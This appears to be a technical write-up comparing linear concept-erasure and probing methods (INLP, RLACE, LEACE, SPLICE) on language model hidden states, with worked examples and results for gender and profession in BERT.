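Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe embeddings of 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy in separating male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace.

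The experiment doesn't support that conclusion as a claim about what linear predictors can use. The means of three groups of words differ along at most two independent directions, so removing two directions is enough to achieve linear guardedness on the words used to fit the projection. INLP removes more because of how it searches. Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness by accuracy, while the two-direction result uses convex loss, but this difference is unlikely to account for dozens of directions.

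Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP on gender in word embeddings. The single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP did better on a test of stereotyped associations between groups of words and, to their surprise, improved the embeddings' scores on word similarity.

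The number of unnecessarily removed dimensions can be larger for concepts with more classes. In BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing part of speech, whereas LEACE removed 17.

### Adversarial erasure

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* introduces RLACE, which replaces the sequence of classifiers with a minimax game between a classifier and an orthogonal projection. The user chooses how many dimensions the projection removes. Training adjusts the classifier to predict the concept from the projected hidden states, and adjusts the projection to maximize the classifier's loss. The game has an exact solution in some cases and needs gradient descent in the others.

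The kernel condition implies that if RLACE removes one direction for a two-class concept and achieves linear guardedness, that direction must be the offset. In the example, RLACE would return the horizontal axis, the same subspace as COV. Training may only approximate this subspace, whereas computing the two class means gives it directly.

Belrose and colleagues compared how well INLP, RLACE and LEACE erase gender from BERT's hidden states, removing between 1 and 100 dimensions with the first two. RLACE nearly erased gender with a small change to the hidden states, but INLP did not. LEACE reduced a logistic regression classifier to chance by removing one dimension, and it ran about a hundred times faster.

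### LEACE

Guardedness determines what an eraser's kernel must contain but says nothing about its image. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses this freedom to change the hidden states as little as possible on average. Let μ be the overall mean and C the cross-covariance matrix. The formula is

r(h) = h − W⁻¹ Q W (h − μ).

Here W is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of WC. If the hidden states don't vary in some directions, pseudoinverses replace the inverses. Subtracting μ inside the formula leaves the overall mean unchanged.

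Multiplying the hidden states by W is called whitening because it makes them vary equally in every direction, which also removes the correlations between coordinates. In the example, the rows of W are (2, −1)/√5 and (−1, 3)/√5.

**Whiten.** Multiplying (s + n, n) by W gives

s · (2, −1)/√5 + n · (1, 2)/√5.

The signal and noise directions are now perpendicular. Before whitening, they were (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart.

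Whitening turns the offset (1, 0) into (2, −1)/√5. Projecting out this direction orthogonally removes the s term and leaves n · (1, 2)/√5 unchanged.

To unwhiten the remaining part, we multiply it by the inverse of W, which has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), each divided by √5. This gives (n, n).

LEACE therefore replaces (s + n, n) with (n, n). This removes (s, 0), whose squared length is always 1, so the mean squared edit is 1. Removing the offset orthogonally, as COV does, would give (0, n) and so remove (s + n, 0), whose mean squared length is 2. Both erasers reduce leakage to 50%, but the orthogonal one also deletes the noise in the first coordinate, which carries no information about s. LEACE can keep that noise because x₂ equals it. An appendix to *LEACE* contains a similar example with only four points and the same two mean squared edits.

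The eraser's kernel is the line through (1, 0) and its image is the line through (1, 1). These lines are not perpendicular, so the projection is oblique. An orthogonal projection is optimal only in special cases, such as when the hidden states vary equally in all directions.

LEACE makes the smallest edit because it replaces each coordinate with the closest linear function of the hidden state that has no covariance with the concept. For x₂ = n, that function is x₂ itself, and for x₁ = s + n it is n, which the eraser can compute as x₂. Finding the closest uncorrelated variable is a projection problem in which "at right angles" means "uncorrelated", and whitening makes this match the ordinary geometric meaning. Because each coordinate has its own best replacement, the solution doesn't depend on how errors in different coordinates are weighted. The same formula therefore minimizes the edit for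 every distance that comes from an inner product.

For a two-class concept with offset c, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − c · [w·(h − μ)] / [w·c], where w = Σ⁻¹c.

LEACE moves the hidden state along the class-mean offset, as COV does, but LDA's readout w determines how far. The part it removes is also its estimate of the concept. In the example, this part is (s, 0), and a probe can recover s from it without error. LEACE and COV both project onto the horizontal axis, but their projections differ.

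Here are the scores in the constructed example. The edit is the mean squared distance that the points move when the subspace is removed.

| Estimator | Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPCA, COV, successful RLACE | line through (1, 0) | 84.1% | 50% | 2 |
| LDA, unpenalized logistic regression | line through (1, −1) | 100% | 69.1% | 0.5 |
| Linear regression with λ/N = 1 | line through (2, −1) | 97.7% | 63.1% | 1 |
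| INLP after two rounds | whole plane | 100% | 50% | 3 |
| LEACE | line through (1, 0), oblique projection | 100% | 50% | 1 |

LDA makes the smallest edit but does not erase the concept. INLP matches LEACE on retention and leakage only because it removes everything. These values are exact for a known distribution. With real data, every estimator must use estimated means, covariances or classifier weights.

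### The random baseline

The random subspace that Naowarat and colleagues use as a reference ignores the labels. They draw each coordinate of its spanning vectors from a normal distribution and average the scores over five random subspaces, because a single one can score well by chance. In the example, two random vectors, one for each class, would span the whole plane, so a single random line is more informative. Its retention could range from 50%, if it were the vertical axis, to 100%, if it were the line through (1, −1).

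### Side effects of an oblique projection

An oblique projection can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. The LEACE eraser in the example sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), which is about 41% longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer in turn, the hidden states of some language models grew until the computation failed. SAL, which uses an orthogonal projection, never caused this, although on average it damaged the models' predictions more.

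If erasure would increase the total variance of the hidden states, they replace the LEACE matrix with a weighted average of it and the orthogonal matrix, using just enough of the orthogonal matrix to bring the variance back to its original level. The average still erases the concept because both matrices send the offsets to zero. In the example, LEACE reduces total variance from 3 to 2, so no correction is needed. An average that gave LEACE a weight of α would turn (s + n, n) into (αn, n), with a mean squared edit of 1 + (1 − α)².

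The edit may be smaller if the label of each hidden state is available when the eraser runs. Oracle LEACE subtracts each class's offset from the hidden states in that class, which moves every class mean to the overall mean. Ordinary LEACE must estimate the label from the hidden state. The two methods give the same result in the example because x₁ − x₂ determines s exactly, but Oracle LEACE moves the points less when the classes overlap.

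Making the smallest edit is also only one sensible goal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which keeps LEACE's kernel but uses a different image to preserve the hidden states' covariance with a second label.

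## What the data fix and what they leave free

Whether a concept's subspace is unique depends on what researchers want to do with it. Probes may predict the concept accurately from many subspaces, so high accuracy alone does not identify a unique one. For erasure, each data distribution has exactly one smallest subspace whose removal gives linear guardedness. But many projections remove that subspace, and they differ in what else they change.

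### Many subspaces can have high retention

Retention cannot identify a single subspace when the hidden states carry the same information more than once. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates,

x₁ = s + n₁, x₂ = s + n₂,

where the concept s is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and n₁ and n₂ are independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe on x₁ alone goes wrong only when the noise pushes x₁ across zero, which takes two standard deviations, so its accuracy is 97.7%. The same is true of x₂. A probe on both coordinates can average them, which reduces the noise to 0.35 and raises the accuracy to 99.8%. Removing either coordinate leaves the other, so leakage is also 97.7%.

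The two axes are not the only candidates. Here are the scores, in percent, for several lines through the origin, all with orthogonal projections:

| Angle to the horizontal axis | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (horizontal axis) | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 30° | 99.7 | 76.8 |
| 45° (diagonal) | 99.8 | 50.0 |
| 90° (vertical axis) | 97.7 | 97.7 |

Every line between the two axes has a retention of at least 97.7%, and the diagonal has the highest by a small margin. Turning the line 15° away from the diagonal adds about eight errors per 10,000 examples but raises leakage by almost 27 percentage points. An experimenter who looked only at retention would have trouble telling the two lines apart. If the second coordinate were an exact copy of the first, noise included, no single line would be best, because every line except the one at right angles to the diagonal would have the same retention.

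More coordinates allow more redundancy. With 100 coordinates of the same kind, one could average them in 25 groups of four. Each average would predict s with 99.997% accuracy, and the 25 corresponding lines would be mutually orthogonal. In a study that measured only retention, any of these lines would qualify as "the" subspace of s.

This matters for studies of how concepts relate geometrically. Suppose s is a verb's number, t is its tense, and the hidden state is (s, t, s + t). The second axis gives t exactly. The first axis gives s exactly, but so does the line through (0, −1, 1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the third leaves s. The first axis is perpendicular to the tense axis, but the other line is at 45° to it. Two researchers could therefore both report perfect retention for number and disagree about whether number and tense are orthogonal.

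Naowarat and colleagues found that logistic regression and LEACE return different subspaces in BERT, both with high retention, and took this as a sign of redundancy. They point out that earlier work on the structure of concept subspaces mostly used estimators designed for high retention. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), for example, used such subspaces to argue that ELMo and BERT organize grammatical concepts hierarchically. That conclusion may be right, but it may not hold for other subspaces that predict the same concepts equally well. Naowarat and colleagues therefore recommend also checking leakage before drawing conclusions about structure.

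### The smallest subspace to remove is unique

*LEACE* proves that an eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when its kernel contains every column of the cross-covariance matrix. Any subspace whose removal gives guardedness must therefore contain the span of these columns, and removing the span alone is enough. This makes the span the unique smallest such subspace.

Larger subspaces can also give guardedness, but they all contain this one. Two high-retention subspaces may have only the origin in common, as the horizontal and vertical axes do in the redundancy example.

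The result holds even when several coordinates carry the same signal s. In the two-coordinate example, the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the smallest subspace is the diagonal. Removing it orthogonally leaves (n₁ − n₂)/2 in the first coordinate and (n₂ − n₁)/2 in the second, neither of which contains s. With 100 coordinates, the class means differ only along the line through (1, 1, ..., 1). Removing that line subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each one, so s cancels everywhere. Erasing one dimension thus removes information that a probe could have read from any of 25 orthogonal lines, so the number of directions from which a probe can read a concept is a poor guide to how many an eraser has to remove.

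The subspace depends on how researchers define the classes, so "the profession subspace" is the subspace of a particular list of professions. If they merge two professions into one, the new column of the cross-covariance matrix is the sum of the two old columns, so the new subspace lies inside the old one. Splitting a class either enlarges the subspace or leaves it unchanged.

The subspace also depends on the texts or recordings, because a different corpus can have different class means. Researchers can only estimate those means from a sample, so the subspace they remove is itself an estimate. The result concerns only linear guardedness.

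Finally, a subspace can be the right one to remove without being a good one to read the concept from. In the previous section's example, COV finds the smallest subspace, but reading the concept from it produces errors.

### The projection that removes it is not unique

For a two-class concept with class-mean offset c, LEACE subtracts c · [w·(h − μ)] / [w·c] from each hidden state h, where w is LDA's readout. Any other vector not orthogonal to c could replace w, and the eraser would still send the offset to zero. All these erasers have the same kernel, the line through c, but the image of each is the set of vectors orthogonal to its w, so choosing the image means choosing a readout.

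Only the direction of w matters, so a two-class concept in a 768-dimensional space leaves 767 free parameters. For 28 professions, whose offsets span up to 27 dimensions, there are up to 27 × 741 = 20,007. Linear guardedness constrains none of them.

COV uses w = c, which makes the projection orthogonal. LEACE instead makes the smallest edit. The mean squared edit is

|c|² · (variance of w·h) / (w·c)²,

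so minimizing it means finding the readout that separates the class means most strongly relative to its own variance. LDA chooses its readout by essentially the same criterion, which is why the LDA readout appears in the LEACE formula.

Requiring the smallest edit determines the projection only in directions in which the hidden states vary. A sample of 500 hidden states in a 768-dimensional space varies in at most 499 directions, which leaves the projection undetermined in at least 269. LEACE leaves any component in those directions unchanged. This choice has no effect on the examples used for fitting, but new hidden states may vary in those directions.

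### Preserving a second label with SPLICE

Holstege and colleagues designed SPLICE, also written SPLINCE, to remove one concept, such as gender, without damaging a task label such as profession. They require the projection P to meet two conditions:

P · Cov(h, concept) = 0 and P · Cov(h, task) = Cov(h, task).

The first condition puts the concept's offsets in the projection's kernel, and the second puts the task's offsets in its image. Their first theorem gives a formula for the projection that meets both conditions with the smallest mean squared edit. The theorem requires that the spans of the two sets of offsets share no direction, because no projection can delete and preserve the same direction.

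A small example shows the differences. Suppose the first coordinate of a verb's hidden state is its number s and the second is its tense t. Both equal 1 or −1 equally often, and they agree for 80% of verbs, which gives a correlation of 0.6. The covariance of the hidden state with number is (1, 0.6), because a verb's number partly predicts its tense. Its covariance with tense is (0.6, 1). An eraser for number has to delete the direction (1, 0.6), which leaves only one dimension. All three erasers therefore leave the same quantity, t − 0.6s, and differ only in the vector they multiply it by:

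| Eraser | t − 0.6s multiplies | New covariance with tense | Mean squared edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COV | (−0.44, 0.74) | (−0.28, 0.47) | 1.53 |
| LEACE | (0, 1) | (0, 0.64) | 1.36 |
| SPLICE | (0.94, 1.56) | (0.6, 1) | 2.13 |

SPLICE restores the original covariance with tense but makes the largest edit. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE prioritizes preserving the covariance over keeping the edit small, which can distort the hidden states. They call it a conjecture that task information lies in the directions that covary with the task, and say they have no theory of when SPLICE should outperform LEACE.

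LEACE and SPLICE give the same result only if whitening makes the concept's offsets perpendicular to the task's. Right angles in the original space are neither necessary nor sufficient. In the earlier hidden state (s, t, s + t), with s and t uncorrelated and of equal variance, the offsets for number and tense lie along (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which are 60° apart but become perpendicular after whitening. LEACE replaces the hidden state with (0, t, t), which already preserves the covariance with tense, so SPLICE makes the same edit.

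### When the choice of image makes no difference

The three erasers in the table are interchangeable for a linear regression that predicts tense without penalizing large weights. Each gives the regression the same quantity, t − 0.6s, on a different scale and in a different direction, and the regression can adjust its weights to compensate.

A second theorem by Holstege and colleagues generalizes this. If two projections have the same kernel, linear models retrained without a penalty after each projection make identical predictions for every input, provided the training loss has a unique minimum.

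Two hidden states that coincide after projection A differ by a vector in its kernel. Projection B has the same kernel, so they also coincide after B. The output of A therefore determines the output of B, and vice versa. Because an invertible linear map connects the two outputs, any weights for one have counterparts for the other that give the same predictions, and the best weights for one correspond to the best weights for the other.

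An eraser's kernel determines how much linearly available information it destroys, while its image determines only how the remaining information is arranged. Holstege and colleagues name two situations in which this arrangement usually matters.

The choice of eraser can matter when a model is retrained with a penalty on large weights. In the example, COV leaves a shorter vector than SPLICE does, so the model needs larger weights to get the same output from it, which increases the penalty. When Holstege and colleagues weakened the penalty in a test on short biographies, the differences between the erasers disappeared, as the theorem predicts.

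The theorem also does not apply when the later layers are frozen with the weights they had before the erasure. These weights suit the original arrangement and cannot adapt to a new one. Researchers usually keep the later layers frozen when they erase a concept inside a language model to see how its behaviour changes.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, the method on which COV is based. They concluded that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech. Their version of SAL also lacked the constant that keeps the overall mean in place, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, much of the apparent reliance on a concept can be damage from the choice of projection.

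The requirement of a unique minimum is a further limitation. If a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, unpenalized logistic regression has no best weights, because scaling up weights that separate them always reduces the loss further. This often happens in experiments with many dimensions and few examples.

### LEACE reads like LDA and removes like COV

The theorem about retraining also has a consequence for the four measures of Naowarat and colleagues. It follows from combining their paper with that of Holstege and colleagues, though neither group reports it as a finding.

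Let C be the cross-covariance matrix and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and assume that Σ has an inverse. The projection that keeps the concept then has the following image and kernel under each estimator:

| Estimator | Image | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| COV | span of C | everything perpendicular to the span of C |
| LDA | span of Σ⁻¹C | everything perpendicular to the span of Σ⁻¹C |
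| LEACE | span of C | everything perpendicular to the span of Σ⁻¹C |

The rows for COV and LDA hold because both methods use orthogonal projections. For LEACE, the projection is W⁻¹QW, where W is the whitening matrix and Q projects orthogonally onto the span of WC. Its image is the span of C, because W⁻¹ maps the span of WC back to the span of C. The projection sends h to zero exactly when Wh is perpendicular to every column of WC. Since W² = Σ⁻¹, this is equivalent to h being perpendicular to every column of Σ⁻¹C.

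For retention and purity, the probe receives the part of the hidden state that the projection keeps. The probe's predictions depend on the projection only through its kernel, which is the same for LEACE and LDA. LEACE and LDA should therefore have the same retention and purity.

For leakage and interference, the probe receives the remainder. The eraser that produces the remainder swaps the image and the kernel, so it deletes the span of C under both LEACE and COV. The two estimators should therefore have the same leakage and interference.

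The constructed example in the previous section fits this pattern because LEACE matched LDA on retention and COV on leakage. Measured scores for pretrained BERT also fit it to within 0.1 percentage points, but less closely after fine-tuning.

Once researchers have estimated C and Σ from one set of examples, the projections stay fixed, and their kernels match on any other set. LEACE and COV should therefore leak equally on new samples, even when both fail to erase the concept there. A penalty on the probe's weights can make their leakage differ, and so can an LDA implementation that alters its covariance estimate for stability.

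Leakage and interference therefore cannot show whether LEACE's projection is better than COV's when the experimenter retrains the probes without a penalty. Any advantage would have to appear in retention or purity, or in a model with frozen layers. Good retention under LEACE also does not show that the span of C has good retention under other projections, because the result may be largely due to the readout that LEACE shares with LDA.

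### Distributions and affine subspaces in place of one subspace

One response to the lack of a unique subspace is to represent a concept by a probability distribution over vectors. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) do this in *Beyond Single Concept Vector* because a probe's weight vector changes with the training data. They call the distribution a Gaussian concept subspace.

For each concept, such as "bird" or "town", Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions that fit the concept and 5,000 that did not. They drew 1,000 of each kind at random, trained a logistic regression probe on a language model's hidden states for those texts, and kept its weight vector. After repeating this 1,000 times, they fitted a normal distribution to the 1,000 vectors, with a separate mean and variance for each coordinate. They used vectors drawn from near the mean as versions of the concept vector.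 They steered models towards more joyful film reviews with these vectors, and report that doing so can balance the strength of the steering against the fluency of the text.

The result is a normal distribution that varies in every coordinate, so despite its name it covers the whole space rather than a linear subspace. It also treats the coordinates as independent, which discards any correlations between them. More importantly, its spread reflects the uncertainty of one estimator, not the range of subspaces that would predict the concept. In the two-coordinate redundancy example, probes trained on different samples would all return directions close to the diagonal, and with enough data the distribution would shrink to that single direction, even though each axis alone also has 97.7% retention. The method is useful for measuring how stable a concept vector is, but it does not measure redundancy.

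*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (ICML 2026) proposes representing a concept with more than two classes by an affine subspace, which is a linear subspace shifted so that it need not pass through the origin. The paper introduces ways to find these subspaces and to evaluate how precisely and completely they cover a concept. Its method of steering language models, which samples points from the subspaces, produces more varied behaviour than moving along one direction.

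For example, two classes might have means (5, 3) and (0, −2) and an overall mean of (2, 0). The COV subspace is the diagonal through the origin, which contains neither class mean. Shifting the diagonal to pass through (2, 0) gives a line that contains both. A linear probe can compensate for the shift by adjusting its constant, but the shift matters for steering because points on the unshifted line may be far from any hidden state the model would normally compute.

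*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering multi-class concepts, found that subspaces with several dimensions consistently scored higher than single directions. It also compared affine subspaces with unshifted ones on the small language model Gemma-3-1B, and the results suggest that finding a concept's centre may matter at least as much as finding the right directions. Scores for the affine methods on that model changed little with the number of dimensions, so they give little basis for choosing a particular number.

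## Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues first applied their four measures to the short biographies that Belrose and colleagues had used to test LEACE. They represented each biography by a single vector, BERT's hidden state at the CLS marker that starts every text. They estimated each subspace on the dataset's training split, trained the probes on the development split and scored them on the test split. They treated gender as a two-class social label so they could compare their results with earlier work.

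These are the scores, in percent, of the gender subspaces:

| Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| CPCA | 99.2 | 58.2 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| COV | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| *Best case* | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
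| *Worst case* | 53.5 | 99.1 | 25.3 | 70.0 |

A probe predicts gender from any of the five estimated subspaces about as well as from the full space, so retention is not a reason to prefer any of them. The subspaces do differ sharply in leakage. Removing the logistic regression subspace has almost no effect, and a new probe still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy. Removing the COV or LEACE subspace lowers the accuracy to 58.6%, which is still above the majority baseline of 53.5% because the class means of new biographies differ slightly from those of the training split.

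Purity and interference scores look excellent for nearly every estimator, but the random subspace also matches the best case on both. Two arbitrary directions out of 768 can't separate 28 professions, and removing them does no damage. These scores are therefore weak evidence about how BERT arranges gender and profession.

CPCA has the worst interference, probably because its span includes the overall mean as well as the gender offset. Removing only the offset, as COV does, lowers the profession probe's score by 1.2 percentage points, and CPCA lowers it by another 4.0.

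### Profession

The profession subspaces are much larger, and their scores differ more:

| Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| LDA | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| CPCA | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| COV | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Random | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
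| *Best case* | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
| *Worst case* | 30.0 | 74.7 | 0.9 | 46.5 |

Retention under logistic regression is three points above the supposed best case, partly because a probe with fewer dimensions overfits less. The subspace also contains information that logistic regression learned from the training split, which the full-space probe has no access to.

LEACE reduces profession leakage to the floor, but not gender leakage. This doesn't necessarily mean that it erased profession more thoroughly. The two genders are almost equally common, so a faint trace of gender is enough to change a probe's prediction. A trace of profession must be much stronger to change the prediction from the most common profession, which is correct for 30% of biographies.

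The choice of estimator matters most for purity. A probe predicts gender with 99.2% accuracy from the COV subspace for profession and 73.4% from the LEACE subspace. Both are well above the 53.5% of a perfectly pure subspace, but a fairer reference is a subspace of 28 random directions, from which a probe predicts gender with 95.4% accuracy. A subspace of this size therefore contains most of the gender information by default, and LEACE and LDA exclude much of it.

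Erasing profession with LEACE raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Logistic regression doesn't cause this damage, but it leaves profession 63.8% predictable, so its low interference partly reflects how little it erases. A probe can predict gender with 86.5% accuracy inside the logistic regression subspace, yet removing that subspace doesn't make gender harder to predict. Naowarat and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT's hidden states encode gender redundantly, and the results support this interpretation.

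The disentanglement between gender and profession is asymmetric. With LEACE, erasing gender lowers the profession probe's accuracy by 1.2 of a possible 44.7 points, while erasing profession lowers the gender probe's accuracy by 14.2 of a possible 45.6. Naowarat and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the different sizes of the subspaces. Size explains the purity scores well, but it can't fully explain the interference, because removing 28 random directions leaves the gender error at 0.9%. The profession offsets must point partly in directions that gender probes use, as one would expect if some professions employ more women than others.

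### LEACE's match with LDA and COV

The projections' kernels imply that LEACE should have the same retention and purity as LDA, and the same leakage and interference as COV. In the two tables, seven of the eight comparisons match to the last digit reported, and the eighth (profession interference) differs by 0.1.

The gender rows are a weak test because most estimators have nearly the same retention and purity there. The profession rows are a better test. LEACE and COV project onto the same subspace, but LEACE's purity is 26.6% and COV's is 0.8%. LDA has the same purity as LEACE, although it projects onto a different subspace.

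Naowarat and colleagues group logistic regression and LDA as estimators with high leakage and low interference, and CPCA, COV and LEACE as estimators with lower leakage and higher interference. This grouping is right for those two measures, but for retention and purity, LEACE belongs with LDA.

### Is the high-retention subspace unique?

Naowarat and colleagues infer that high-retention subspaces may not be unique because LEACE and logistic regression have the same retention for gender but very different leakage.

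The conclusion is right, but this comparison doesn't establish it. LEACE's retention depends on LDA's readout, so it doesn't measure how well a probe could read gender from an orthogonal projection onto LEACE's subspace. The same pattern can appear when only one line has perfect retention. In the constructed hidden state (s + n, n), LEACE and LDA both reach 100% retention but differ in leakage, although retention on LEACE's own line is only 84.1% under COV's orthogonal projection.

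The comparison between COV and logistic regression is cleaner because both use orthogonal projections, so the subspace alone determines all four scores. Their retention for gender is almost equal (99.1% and 99.3%), but their leakage differs (58.6% and 98.7%). The two methods must therefore find different subspaces, and gender is readable from both.

This doesn't measure how far apart they are, since a small rotation can change leakage a lot. The logistic regression row shows how far apart they can be, without a second estimator. Its leakage of 98.7% is the accuracy of a probe that reads gender from what remains after the removal, along one direction perpendicular to everything removed. BERT's hidden states therefore contain two perpendicular subspaces from which a probe can read gender, with 99.3% and 98.7% accuracy. This is not true of just any two subspaces, since the random subspace has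 a retention of only 60.3%.

The evidence is weaker for profession. COV's retention is 5.7 points below that of logistic regression, and removing the logistic regression subspace lowers accuracy from 74.7% to 63.8%. Much of the information, but not all of it, exists outside that subspace in the hidden states.

### After fine-tuning

Naowarat and colleagues repeated the experiment on a BERT model that Ravfogel and colleagues had fine-tuned to classify professions. They averaged the scores over five copies trained from different random seeds.

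| Concept | Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 96.9 | 92.7 | 69.9 | 15.9 |
| | LDA | 95.9 | 94.1 | 70.1 | 15.8 |
| | CPCA | 73.6 | 66.6 | 48.7 | 16.9 |
| | COV | 72.9 | 67.8 | 54.1 | 15.9 |
| | LEACE | 95.9 | 68.5 | 70.1 | 15.9 |
| | Random | 55.3 | 96.1 | 62.3 | 15.9 |
| | *Best case* | 96.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 15.9 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 84.7 | 84.1 | 12.9 | 4.5 |
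| | LDA | 84.4 | 84.2 | 36.9 | 4.4 |
| | CPCA | 84.5 | 37.9 | 10.8 | 14.9 |
| | COV | 84.5 | 37.9 | 11.1 | 15.0 |
| | LEACE | 84.4 | 38.0 | 36.9 | 13.8 |
| | Random | 84.1 | 84.2 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| | *Best case* | 84.1 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 3.9 |

The gender rows show why LEACE's retention can mislead. LEACE and COV still project onto the same line, but a probe predicts gender with 95.9% accuracy after LEACE's projection and 72.9% after COV's, which is orthogonal. The line through the gender offset therefore represents gender less well than LEACE's result alone would suggest. After COV's projection, a probe also predicts profession with 45.9% accuracy, well above the 30.0% baseline.

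The match with LDA remains exact, while the match with COV has gaps of 0.7 points for gender leakage and 1.2 points for profession interference. Penalizing the probe's weights or stopping its training early could cause such gaps.

For profession, retention no longer distinguishes one subspace from another, because a random subspace has a retention of 84.1%, the same as the full space. Two random 28-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space almost certainly share only the origin, so any number of unrelated subspaces can hold profession equally well. Fine-tuning has probably pushed the professions so far apart that almost any 28 directions separate them.

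LEACE leaks more than before, at 68.5% for gender and 38.0% for profession. Naowarat and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have increased redundancy. Greater redundancy fits the random subspace result and the 84.1% leakage under logistic regression, but it can't directly cause LEACE's leakage, because LEACE removes every copy of a concept at once. LEACE can leak only to the extent that the class-mean offsets in new biographies differ from those in the biographies it was fitted on.

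Naowarat and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning made profession information more salient and suppressed gender information. As evidence for the first claim, they cite the random subspace's higher retention for profession and a rise in profession purity under all estimators, although purity fell slightly under logistic regression, from 13.5% to 12.9%. For the second, they cite the random subspace's lower retention for gender (55.3%, down from 60.3%) and an overall fall in gender purity. But gender purity is the error for profession, so its fall shows that profession became easier to read and doesn't show that gender became harder to read. The drop in full-space accuracy for gender, from 99.1% to 96.1%, is more direct evidence of suppression.

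### Earlier claims about the geometry of concepts

Naowarat and colleagues warn about conclusions drawn from a single high-retention subspace. They apply this warning to three earlier studies, which it affects to different degrees.

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest subspace from which a probe could predict a concept within five points of the best achievable accuracy. Their main experiments trained a projection jointly with a small neural network, although Naowarat and colleagues class the estimator as logistic regression. Hernandez and Andreas needed between 4 and 10 dimensions for the 45 part-of-speech tags, depending on the layer of BERT, and between 26 and 256 when they assigned tags to words arbitrarily. These results depend only on a small subspace existing, so they hold even if there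 are others.

Their claim that the subspaces form a hierarchy is less secure. They searched inside the part-of-speech subspace for a smaller one that could distinguish kinds of noun, and found one in many layers, but not in three of the five BERT layers they tested. A different part-of-speech subspace with the same accuracy might have given a different answer in any of those layers. The noun task has five labels, counting "not a noun", and a linear probe with five labels uses at most four directions, so the four-dimensional noun subspace that Hernandez and Andreas later used is no smaller than one would expect from the labels alone. Their verb subspace is better evidence of compactness, because it has three dimensions for seven labels.

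Angles are the most sensitive to the choice of subspace. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) concluded that multilingual models encode information along orthogonal language-sensitive and language-neutral axes. Naowarat and colleagues list this study under LDA, which finds readout directions. In BERT, removing LDA's gender direction leaves gender 99.0% predictable, so that direction is only one of several from which an experimenter could have measured angles. Measuring leakage would be a simple way to test whether the same is true of language in a multilingual model.

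Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, made a more specific claim about angles. They worked with unembedding vectors, which a language model multiplies with its final hidden state to score each possible next word. After whitening these vectors, they used a form of LDA to compute one vector for each concept. If p is the vector for "animal" and c is the vector for "mammal", their theory predicts that

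p · (c − p) = 0,

so that whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues tested this on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, using the language model Gemma.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They ran the original code on five lists of unrelated words, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found the same pattern. They also found it with an untrained model's random unembedding vectors. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the vector for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

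Part of their explanation is that whitening pushes the word vectors towards right angles. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. Suppose a, b and c are three such vectors of length 1, and an invented category contains just those three words. Its average is p = (a + b + c)/3. Then p · a and p · p both equal 1/3, so p · (a − p) is zero, and the category fits the theory even though it is meaningless. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum instead of the average, which would give −2, but their conclusion holds for the average.) Gemma has more words than dimensions, so its vectors can't all be perpendicular, but in its 2,048 dimensions the cosine between two random vectors is typically only about 0.02.

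However, high dimension alone does not produce the predicted zero. If p and c are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, p · c is zero and p · (c − p) is −p · p, so the cosine between p and c − p is about −0.71. The invented category gives zero because a is one of the words that make up p. A reader's comment on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a similar point, that a plot of the animal and mammal vectors could hardly have looked different because every word for a mammal also goes into the animal vector.

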